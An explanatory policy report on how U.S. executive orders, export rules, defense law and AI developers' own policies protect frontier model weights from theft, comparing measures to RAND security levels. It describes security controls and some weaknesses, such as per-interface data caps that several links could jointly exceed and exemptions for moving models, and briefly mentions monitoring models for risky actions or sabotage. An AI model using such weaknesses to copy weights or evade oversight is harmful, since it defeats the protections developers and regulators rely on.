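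The clause covers "facilities, equipment, devices, systems, data, and other property", with AI model weights listed as an example. Written training methods would count as data, and so would the parts of a checkpoint that are not weights. The clause applies to this property if someone has "developed, acquired, modified, used, or stored" it at the site or in the course of work performed there. The second alternative matters for remote work, because a laptop that a researcher in another state uses to control a training run is arguably used in the course of work at the site.

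The Commerce Secretary, acting through the directors of NIST and AISI, had to "identify available standards and guidelines", which meant choosing from existing documents by whatever method NIST thought suitable. In January 2025 there was no finished federal standard written specifically for frontier training facilities, so the first leases would have had to rely mainly on general standards such as SP 800-53.

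Commerce had to consult the secretaries of defense and energy, whose departments would lease out the land, and the director of national intelligence, whose agencies know the most about foreign spies. None of the three had a veto. Commerce did not have to consult the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, although the Defense Department had to consult Homeland Security on the separate rules for hardware.

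The chosen standards "should reflect" guidance that NIST had written under two earlier orders. Under Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, NIST worked mainly on secure software and its supply chain. Under Executive Order 14110, it extended its guidance on secure software development to generative AI and dual-use models. Neither set of guidance has much about guards, fences or locks, though the lease term also covers physical security.

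The day after Biden signed the order, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) published the second draft of its voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). One of the draft's seven objectives is to protect a model from unauthorized access "if necessary". It recommends limiting who can reach the weights, requiring two people for sensitive actions, and guarding against the removal of large amounts of data. If the risk of theft rises, it also advises a developer that depends on keeping a model secret to adjust or halt development until that risk is under control.

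That advice is more demanding than most of what RAND listed, since RAND did not ask anyone to stop training. But the objective has only nine short recommendations, with no numerical limits and no levels for different attackers. It refers readers to SP 800-53 and other existing documents for the details. A landlord could not easily have used it to decide whether a tenant was in breach.

### AISI's two further duties

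The same clause gave AISI two more tasks, neither with a deadline. The first was to develop "security guidelines for frontier AI training and operation". These were meant to improve the leasing framework over time by supplying what the available standards lacked. The order does not specify whether new guidelines would apply to leases already signed. A lease could have required the company to follow each new version, but a company spending billions of dollars on a building would probably have resisted agreeing to rules it had not seen.

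The second job, which had to be part of the work on guidelines, was to evaluate "comprehensively" the security implications of publicly available models that AISI considered globally significant. This job is harder to interpret because "publicly available" could also include models that the public can use through a website but not download. NSM-25 had defined an "open-weight model" as one whose weights are widely available, typically through public release, but the January order did not use that term.

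"Security implications" is also ambiguous. It may mean the harm people could do with these models, or how their availability affects the need to guard other models, since a developer gains little by hiding something anyone can already download. The second meaning probably matters at least as much as the first, because the evaluation is part of the work on guidelines for frontier training.

### Model testing, investors and hardware

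Another lease term, section 4(h)(v), required companies that owned or operated a frontier AI data center on a leased site to sign a memorandum of understanding with AISI for joint research and evaluations. This work would assess national-security and other significant risks from models developed, run or stored there. AISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been voluntary, as was the testing in NSM-25. The lease would have made a similar agreement compulsory for its signatories, but it gave AISI no power to stop a model's release.

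Section 4(h)(vi) required companies to report investments from anyone involved in building, owning or running the data center, or in developing and using its models. They also had to limit the role of any person whom the Defense or Energy secretary considered a national-security concern. An investor with a board seat may be able to ask for technical briefings or help choose suppliers without breaking into anything, which is why NSM-25 listed investment schemes alongside espionage.

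Section 4(i) gave the Defense Department a year to issue regulations protecting computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations. The section named the order's only specific security benchmark, the high-impact standards of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). FedRAMP approves cloud services for federal agencies and bases its requirements on SP 800-53. The Energy Department had to impose substantively the same rules on its own sites as far as the law allowed.

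Section 4(i) also appears to contain a drafting error. The hardware rules were meant to build on requirements under "subsection 4(g)(iv)", but in the Federal Register text that subsection is the criterion for judging bidders' security. The drafters almost certainly meant 4(h)(iv). A company facing a penalty might have tried to use the mistake in its defense.

### When a model leaves the site

Suppose a company leases Energy Department land and trains a model there. It copies the finished weights to its office, where researchers study them, and then to a second cluster on private land, which runs the model for customers. Later it uses the second cluster to train other models.

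| Item | Does section 4(h)(iv) reach it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and checkpoints at the leased site | Yes | The company developed and stores them there |
| The copy in the office | Probably | The company developed these weights at the site |
| The copy on the second cluster | Probably | Same reason |
| The second cluster's chips, power and cooling | No | They are not at the site and play no part in work there |
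| A version fine-tuned on the second cluster | Unclear | It comes from the site's weights, but the clause does not mention derived models |
| A new model trained from scratch on the second cluster | No, in general | The company did the work elsewhere |

The most important case is that of the two copies, one at the site and one in the company's office. The better reading is that the duty covers both, because the clause lists "developed" and "stored" as alternatives, so weights developed at the site qualify wherever the company later keeps them. A narrower reading would limit the duty to the site, since a lease concerns land and the office copy is a separate file that isn't stored there. But a thief could then avoid the site's security by taking the office copy, which would defeat the purpose of the clause. No court ever had to choose between the two readings.

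Even so, the standards would apply only to the weights on the second cluster, not to the cluster itself. If the chosen standard required encryption in storage, the company would have to encrypt the copy there. It would not have to protect the cooling system from sabotage, because a shutdown would leave the weights intact. If a cloud provider owned the second cluster, the company would have to write the security requirements into their contract.

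The new model is the biggest gap because the company could train it on private land with no duty under the lease, even though it might be more capable than the first and more worth stealing. The clause might still cover some of what goes into it, such as training data or code that the company developed at the leased site. A careful landlord could have covered copies and fine-tuned versions by defining them in the lease. Extending the lease to unrelated work on private land would have been much harder to justify and would have given companies a reason not to bid.

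### Is it worth guarding weights when others are public?

Some engineers think efforts to secure model weights are misguided, since developers around the world publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download. Muffett made this case in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, a reply to RAND. RAND had argued that protecting frontier models would become more important as they became more capable, but Muffett expects it to become less important.

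Muffett mainly compares AI with Unix, an operating system that AT&T licensed to universities under strict terms from the 1970s. People copied the source code anyway. Then in the 1990s Linux, a free alternative with public code, became good enough to replace Unix, and keeping the Unix code secret no longer mattered much. Muffett sees AI going the same way, but faster. In less than two years, the field went from the first leak of a major company's model to hobbyists running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. On this view, RAND's advice would suit a personnel database, but an AI developer does better to publish its work and stay ahead by improving it quickly.

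The Unix story shows that secrecy loses its value, but secrecy may still have had value until Linux caught up, which took about 20 years by Muffett's own dates. AT&T also had to give universities its source code so they could do research with it, whereas an AI company can sell access to a model without handing over the weights. So the dispute depends largely on how far public models are behind the best private ones.

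In recent tests, open-weight models were several months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind across a range of benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the same model did about as well on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks as a model released five months earlier. GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) considered probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, was four months behind. In 2025, UK AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

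These figures compare release dates, but companies usually have a model for some time before releasing it, so a thief who took unreleased weights could gain more than four to eight months. However, gaps on narrow tasks may not carry over to harder ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another new Chinese model, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models when tested in July 2026.

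A few months can matter if a model has a dangerous new ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and argues that this lead gives people time to notice a danger and prepare before everyone can download a comparable model. If the new model is good at finding software flaws, defenders can use it to fix them first. Theft of the weights removes that head start. But the case for guarding weights gets weaker as the gap narrows, and the British figures suggest it is narrowing, at least for cybersecurity.

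Supporters of open weights need not accept Muffett's conclusion. An industry letter from Microsoft (2026) argues that defenders need capable open models and that closed models can be breached too, but it concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them. Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private, opposes banning open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Both positions are compatible with guarding a model closely while its developer assesses whether it is safe to release.

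The best reply to Muffett is that a model's protection should depend on what its theft would add to the models already available. AISI's draft took this approach, advising developers to compare a model's risks with those of existing tools and to protect it only "if necessary". In 2024 the NTIA also recommended that the government track the difference in capabilities between open and proprietary models before deciding on restrictions. AISI was required to evaluate public models, and those evaluations would have supplied the facts for such a comparison.

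Section 4(h)(iv) itself made no exception for public weights. If a company downloaded an open model and ran it at the leased site, the clause would cover that copy, although keeping it secret would achieve nothing. The company would still want to prevent tampering, because an altered copy could give its customers bad answers or write insecure code. But a high rating for integrity would also bring in the high baseline's secrecy controls, so NIST would have needed an overlay to remove them.

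## 2025: what was withdrawn and what replaced it

On January 15, 2025, the day after Biden signed the leasing order, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which most people called the diffusion rule. BIS wrote it mainly to decide which countries could buy advanced AI chips and on what terms, but it also restricted where companies could send model weights. The rule already contained a list of security standards for data centers, although the leasing order had just told NIST, another Commerce agency, to find such standards.

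Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes this as the first export control on model weights. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), it applied to closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 2023 reporting order had used the same threshold. By the 6ND estimate, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would cross it after about 41 trillion tokens of training, 2.6 times as many as Meta used.

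The government gave its reasons in the rule's opening pages, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Officials had concluded that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. They also thought the models could do a lot of good if vetted users worked with them under secure conditions.

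A ban on sending weights to China would not have stopped a Chinese company from training a model on rented chips in another country and downloading the weights. BIS tried to prevent this by presuming that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorized export of the weights, as National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains.

### The conditions for approved data centers

A data center operator could avoid applying for a license for each shipment of chips by becoming a "validated end user", a customer that BIS had vetted in advance. In return, it had to accept a long list of conditions. Several refer to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

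| Area | What the operator had to do | Documents named |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Meet the requirements for high-impact cloud services, plus nine more controls | SP 800-53, FedRAMP High |
| AI systems | Log their use and follow government advice on deploying them | A National Security Agency guide and the civilian cybersecurity agency's performance goals |
| Buildings | Have no windows in server areas, and keep either roving guards around the clock or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response | Three sections of the Defense Department's building criteria for rooms holding highly classified information |
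| Staff | Vet everyone with access, exclude people who had worked for an embargoed country's government or military from unescorted entry, and run an insider-threat program | The civilian cybersecurity agency's guide to insider threats |
| Chips in transit | Track custody, inspect deliveries and report theft or tampering within 30 days | None |
| Ownership | Show that no embargoed country had control or influence | The government's manual for contractors with classified work |

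Under the measure in the first row, BIS told operators to rate weights as high impact for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and to give secret training techniques the same ratings. Users of SP 800-53 would otherwise have had to choose these ratings themselves. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year.

The nine extra controls included break-in tests of the building, continuous guards and a permanent security operations center. One of the nine, on the security of contractors' staff, was redundant because every SP 800-53 baseline already includes it. The list left out dual authorization, so one administrator with the right permissions could still have copied a full set of weights unless the operator added that safeguard.

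BIS also wrote rules specifically for weights. Operators had to keep them on devices that held no other organization's data. For every interface with direct or indirect access to the weights, operators had to determine the data rate its legitimate purpose required and block anything above it. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, users could access them only through a narrow, reviewed set of functions, such as running or fine-tuning the model.

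For a model as large as Llama, the six-month threshold works out to about 51 kilobytes a second. A one-gigabit office connection is about 2,400 times faster. An engineer bribed by a foreign service therefore could not have had an ordinary login to the server that held the weights, and would have had to use the reviewed functions. This restriction is close to the first of the three methods RAND suggested for SL3.

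However, the threshold applied to each interface separately, which was a weakness. A link that could release the whole model in seven months would have fallen outside the strictest requirement, and someone who controlled ten such links could have taken the model in three weeks. RAND had suggested capping the total at 1 percent of the weights per year, but the diffusion rule had no equivalent limit.

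The rule expressly allowed developers to publish their weights, and companies did not need BIS's approval to train a model in their own American data centers and keep the weights there. The leasing order would have covered some domestic sites, but only on federal land, so a training cluster on private land could have remained outside both measures.

### Rescission in May, repeal in November of the following year

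Companies were due to comply with most of the diffusion rule from May 15, 2025, and with its conditions on general security, AI systems and staff from January 15, 2026. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

BIS argued that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who ran BIS, called the previous administration's policies ill-conceived and counterproductive, and promised to share American technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the rule covered, had called it misguided when it was issued.

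Supporters of the rule wanted to limit adversaries' access to what they would need to train advanced models, and to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* observed after the announcement that these concerns had not gone away. BIS objected mainly to the rule's complexity and its effect on trade and diplomacy. Those objections do not show that the security conditions for weights were wrong, and BIS could have kept those conditions while dropping the country limits. It did something similar for chips in January 2026, when it began to consider some exports case by case if the exporter met criteria that included security, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

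An agency usually has to issue a new regulation to repeal an old one, but BIS had issued only a press release. BIS wrote in the web version that it had "announced" a rescission and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress. GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) concluded that Commerce should have, and noted that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect.

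This left companies with a binding rule that the government had promised not to enforce, though the law gives it five years to bring a case over export violations. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

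The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the formal repeal on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This rule removes most of the diffusion rule, including the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its place, BIS now requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

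The November rule therefore again addresses the problem of rented chips but drops the control on weights. BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, so no operator had to prove that it met the rule's conditions for guarding weights.

### How the leasing order ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which ended the presidential mandate for developers to report how they protected their weights. The leasing order remained in force until July 23, when section 4 of Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), revoked it. The section made no exception for NIST's search for standards or AISI's guidelines on frontier training, so both duties ended with the leasing scheme.

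In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House objected to the old order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). That objection does not explain dropping the security term, which had nothing to do with either subject.

There is no public sign that NIST had named any standards by then, more than three weeks after the lease framework was due. The clause ended without the public learning which standards NIST would have chosen.

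Both orders promote data centers on federal land, but they have very different terms.

| | Order 14141, January 2025 | Order 14318, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Departments offering land | Defense, Energy | Defense, Energy, Interior |
| Main test for a project | Able to train a frontier model | Over 100 megawatts of new demand, or at least $500 million of investment |
| Security standards | Leases must require standards that NIST and AISI identify | None |
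| Model testing | Agreement with AISI | None |
| Foreign investors | Companies report investments and limit some investors' roles | None |
| Computing hardware | Defense Department regulations, with penalties | None |

The new order's only security wording for tenants is in section 9, which lets the Defense Department lease land on its bases "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection is the military's term for keeping its own people, equipment and buildings safe. A base commander could use this wording to keep a tenant's contractors away from the runway, but it does not require the tenant to encrypt model checkpoints.

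### Land without the old clause

In April 2025 the Energy Department asked companies for their views on 16 possible sites. On July 24, the day after the new order, it selected four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. All four have a long history of nuclear work. In October the Air Force invited proposals for land at five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia.

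Such places have fences, guards and controlled gates, which a developer would otherwise have to pay for. These defenses help stop someone from walking in and stealing a server, but they do little against an intruder who enters over the network or an employee who is allowed through the gate. On a large reservation, a data center may also be well outside the most heavily guarded area.

The Energy and Defense departments could still write stronger terms into their leases, because the laws cited in the new order let their secretaries set terms that promote national security, national defense or the public interest. Either secretary could copy the old clause into a lease and add a list of standards. In January 2025 they had to include such a clause as far as the law allowed, but now they may leave it out.

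The Defense Department's leasing law normally requires it to keep the right to revoke a lease at any time, which also gives tenants a strong reason to fix security problems. The secretary can waive that right, and developers will probably ask for the waiver because banks will be reluctant to lend billions of dollars for a building on land the government can take back at will.

The loss of the clause matters most for copies of the weights kept off the site, such as in a company's office or on a second cluster. The old clause would probably have covered them. Under the new order, security standards apply to those copies only if the department negotiates for that, and drafters focused on land, power and roads could easily write a lease that covers only the building.

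### What the AI Action Plan asks for

On the same day as the new order, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommends more than 90 policies. Two of them revive parts of the work the order had just ended.

The first is to create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The plan gives the lead to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, working with industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research centers. The standards are meant to help these data centers resist attacks by the most determined and capable states, which is roughly the aim of RAND's SL5.

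This recommendation is more ambitious than the old clause because it calls for new standards, while the clause asked NIST to identify available ones. It is also narrower, because it concerns data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, where AI is expected to process some of the government's most secret data. A company training a commercial model in its own building is outside that purpose, even if a foreign state wants the model just as badly. The plan sets no deadline and does not itself make the standards mandatory. NIST published its first draft on AI data center security a year later.

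The second recommendation is for CAISI, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies to work with leading American AI companies to protect the companies' innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. "Innovations" can include training methods as well as weights. The plan also calls for a center, led by Homeland Security, to share information about threats to AI security.

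Developers aiming for SL5 would probably need this kind of help, but no rule requires a developer to accept it or to act on the briefings.

### Congress turns to defense contracts

In December 2025, Congress took a firmer approach through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defense policy. Section 1513 covers the security of AI that the Defense Department buys. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the text under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). In *CMMC for AI*, Ferraro called the provision an important first.

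The section requires the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards, and then to change the department's contracting rules so that suppliers have to follow it. The framework applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department under a contract or other agreement, including a cloud provider that only stores the files. By the summer of 2025 the department had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the framework could cover several leading developers.

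The definition of what they must protect is also wide. It covers an AI system the department has acquired and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. Its examples are source code, weights, training data, details of methods and algorithms, and software for testing whether the system is trustworthy.

The leasing clause depended on where a company worked, so it would not have covered a new model that a company trained from scratch on private land. Because section 1513 depends on what a company sells, it can cover that model's weights, its training data and the methods behind it, wherever the company keeps them, if the Defense Department buys the model. A developer that sells nothing to the department has no duty under the section, even if it trains on an Air Force base.

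One hard case is a department that pays only to send questions to a model on the developer's servers. The developer could argue that the department has bought a service, not "acquired" the system. The government could answer that the section covers companies that host AI, which would make little sense if hosted models fell outside it. The government's argument seems stronger, but the contracting rules will need to settle the point.

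### Building on existing frameworks

The framework must draw as far as feasible on existing documents, including NIST's SP 800 series, which contains SP 800-53 and SP 800-171. It must also extend the department's own programs, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether suppliers follow the security requirements in their contracts.

CMMC protects sensitive information that the government gives to a supplier or that a supplier produces on the government's behalf. It normally does not cover a commercial developer's weights, because the company trained the model for its own customers before the department bought it. A supplier could therefore pass its CMMC assessment while keeping its own model on a poorly secured server. Section 1513 requires the secretary to close this gap.

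Protection must be proportional to the harm that would result if someone stole or tampered with the technology. The most capable systems take priority, and the strictest tier must be protected about as well as national security systems, which are military and intelligence systems with their own security rules. For a frontier model, this could require much more than the high baseline in SP 800-53.

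Congress also required the secretary to weigh any slowdown in AI development against the benefit of better security, and to tailor the requirements to what each company does. A firm that only stores weights should not face rules meant for one that trains models. The drafters had reason to worry about the burden on companies, since a developer might stop selling to the department if it had to rebuild its research network to continue. But the text gives no method for comparing a delay of some months with a lower chance of theft, so a secretary could claim to have followed it with either weak or strict requirements.

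### The deadlines

Section 1513 sets no date for the framework or the new contracting rules. Its only deadline is for a progress report to the congressional defense committees, due within 180 days of the act's passage on December 18, 2025, or by June 16, 2026. It is not publicly known whether the department delivered the report on time. The framework must include a timetable, but companies will not see it until the department issues the framework.

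Section 1512, a companion provision with firmer dates, required a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days that covers the full life of a system and includes staff training, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. A comprehensive report was due on August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. The policy governs the department's own use of AI, so it does not by itself change what a supplier must do.

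Congress can amend these provisions every year. For fiscal 2027, a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee proposed adding at least three weapon platforms to a trial of near real-time monitoring and extending the trial to September 2028. The proposal would protect more weapons from cyberattack but would not set a deadline for section 1513, which has none. Until the Defense Department changes its contracting rules, section 1513 binds the secretary, not the companies that hold the weights.

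## 2025 and 2026: how AI companies guard their own weights

Until the Defense Department writes its contracting rules, developers decide for themselves how to protect most frontier weights. Several describe their security in published safety policies but keep the details vague, since details would help a thief. Almost everything outsiders know about this security therefore comes from the companies.

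Anthropic has published the most about how it guards its weights. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the stricter protections, but because of these results it could not rule that out.

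The security half of ASL-3 is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers are criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, activists, ordinary employees, and states that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard does not cover states that target Anthropic in particular, nor about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic reasoned that the model should add little to the harm such attackers can already do. That is plausible for weapons, but a state might also want the model for its economy, hacking operations or AI research.

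ASL-3 also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, which it defines as anyone, whatever their skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's bribed engineer is therefore out of scope, although RAND wanted SL3 to stop that engineer. Before May 14, 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). The company called the wider exclusion a minor revision. It activated ASL-3 the same month, so it looks like Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could meet.

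Anthropic counted more than 100 new controls. Employees' computers run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need a cryptographic signature and sometimes extra reviewers. About 5.2 percent of staff worked in security or related jobs, just above the bottom of Anthropic's own 5 to 10 percent range. Anthropic listed ten notable controls in a February 2026 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. For example, administrators must log in to the cloud again every hour, and the system blocks sensitive commands from unapproved networks even with valid credentials.

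### Limiting how fast data can leave

Of the controls Anthropic highlighted in 2025, the only one it considers unusual is a limit on outgoing data (egress). To set one up, a company first confines the weights to an environment whose outside connections it knows and controls. It then works out how much data has to leave through each connection for legitimate work, such as answering customers, and caps the flow near that amount. If traffic exceeds the cap or follows an unusual pattern, the system can block it and alert the security team, which then investigates.

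Like RAND's example limits, the method works because the weights are so large. A thief would have to copy them slowly to avoid setting off the alarm, and would therefore have to stay hidden for a long time. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, a low enough limit would make theft very difficult even for an attacker who had broken through much of the company's other security. Anthropic also had to learn where its data was going in order to build the limits.

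In May 2025 Anthropic's network limits were "preliminary", and the company expected to lower them over time. It has not published a figure, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic sometimes has to move full copies of a model, for instance to a new data center, and a thief could use any exemption made for that purpose. The company's list of further work in 2025 included reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Network limits also can't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building.

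### Requiring two people to approve access

The second measure is much older than AI; banks and missile crews use versions of it. At Anthropic it has four steps:

1. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, which a remote attacker with a stolen password does not have.
2. The employee gives a reason for the request.
3. A second person authorizes the request at the time it is made.
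4. The system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically.

An intruder who takes over one account can no longer use it to open the weights. Security staff can also check activity around the weights more easily by comparing it with a short list of approved sessions. In its 2024 plans for ASL-3, Anthropic wanted to remove all permanent high-level access to weights.

The weak point is the second person, who may approve requests out of habit. Anthropic saw this happen with its employees, who review many of the commands that Claude Code, its programming tool, proposes to run. Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all commands are harmless and reviewers stop paying attention. Requests for weights are presumably rarer, so approvers may take more care over them.

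The software that trains models and serves customers also reads the weights all day, without a person approving each access. An attacker who can alter that software does not need to request access, so the extra review of code changes matters as much as the approval system.

Cloud companies complicate both measures. Anthropic's standard promises protection from corporate spies, but Anthropic runs its models partly on machines owned by companies that have their own AI models. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including safeguards against their own insiders. An auditor would still have to check whether those controls could stop a senior executive at the partner, who may have authority over the people who operate the controls.

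### Anthropic's revisions in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

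Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 regardless of what other companies do. It recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's SL4 once models can stand in for the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, but if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close to an equally capable model, it would delay its own work as needed until it could argue convincingly that the risk was contained.

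Anthropic's more specific plans are in a public roadmap, which it can change. As of October 19, 2026, the company aimed to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). It had just added goals for the physical security of data centers because it is building more of its own. The July deadline could come months after the company's own recommendation would call for SL4, because Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

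Anthropic has also experimented with isolated networks. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company postponed this project to focus on ordinary improvements, and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they slow people down, but had done little work on the matching physical security. It now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". Another prototype checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would help expose an intruder who had secretly replaced or altered the model.

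### Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind ties its security to RAND's scale. It first recommended a security level for each dangerous capability in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). For models that could help someone cause severe harm, it recommended SL2, which is meant to stop a professional hacker looking for easy targets.

In April 2026 the company raised this to "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher, describes the additions, which include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, round-the-clock incident response, and test attacks that imitate well-resourced opponents. The researcher welcomes the higher standard but notes that the company still relies mainly on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

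Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to pass a model that falls short of the recommended security level, if its existing security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. This is reasonable for a single company, since a thief can target whichever developer has the weakest security. But if every developer adopted the same rule, none would have to improve until another did.

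OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases safeguards on what a model can do. A model with "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development, when its weights may be worth stealing even though no customer has used the model. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject. OpenAI had already disclosed two measures for its research systems in June 2024. More than one person must approve access to storage that holds sensitive weights, and the network can send data only to approved internet addresses. Anthropic's limit, by contrast, is on how much data can leave.

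OpenAI has since begun monitoring its Astra model for risky actions during training and testing, and it planned to recommend security controls to outside organizations that run the riskier tests. In May, it also published a document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a further version of the Preparedness Framework is on the way.

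Meta and xAI have disclosed less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found commitments on weight security in eleven, including Meta's and xAI's. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would restrict the most dangerous models to a small number of experts and protect them from theft as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI's 2025 policy aims to stop motivated non-state attackers.

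| Company | Attackers it aims to stop | Attackers left out | Measures disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, untargeted state attacks | States that target it, insiders with access to weights | Egress limits, two-person approval, approved software only, hourly logins |
| Google DeepMind | Professional hackers, insiders, well-resourced non-state groups | States, by implication | Insider-risk team, background checks, realistic test attacks, 24-hour response |
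| OpenAI | Not set by class of attacker; safeguards depend on the model's capability | Not specified | Approval by several people, approved internet destinations only, monitoring of models |
| Meta | Thieves in general | Not specified, but cost may limit protection | Access for a few experts |
| xAI | Motivated non-state attackers | States, by implication | Little detail |

The table compares companies' promises, so a company with a short entry may still have good security. Google, for example, has defended large data centers from spies for many years and does not have to describe every safeguard in an AI policy.

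### Which RAND level have they reached?

No developer has published an independent audit that assigns it a RAND level. The clearest outside estimate is from Thiergart, who said in May 2025 that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and some companies were much further behind.

Thiergart stressed that none of this was public. The personal estimate drew on contact with the companies through the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. That contact gives Thiergart information that outsiders don't have. But Thiergart also leads a campaign for stronger security and did not name the companies or say how each one scored, and the estimate is now 18 months old.

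The companies' own documents suggest a similar range. Google DeepMind labels its misuse standard as between SL2 and SL3. Anthropic has the bandwidth limits, approval system and staffing that RAND associated with SL3, but it doesn't claim to stop an insider with access to the weights. In 2024, RAND thought a determined company could come close to SL3 by mid-2025, so both companies seem to be near that schedule or somewhat behind it.

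AI companies are further from being able to defend against states. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that stopping them, or sophisticated insiders, would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In August it again excluded both groups from the attackers it could stop and added that no frontier developer meets that standard, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's document. Anthropic can't fully know its rivals' defenses, but it had nothing to gain from admitting its own shortfall. It again listed ten controls and redacted caveats on six, without identifying which six.

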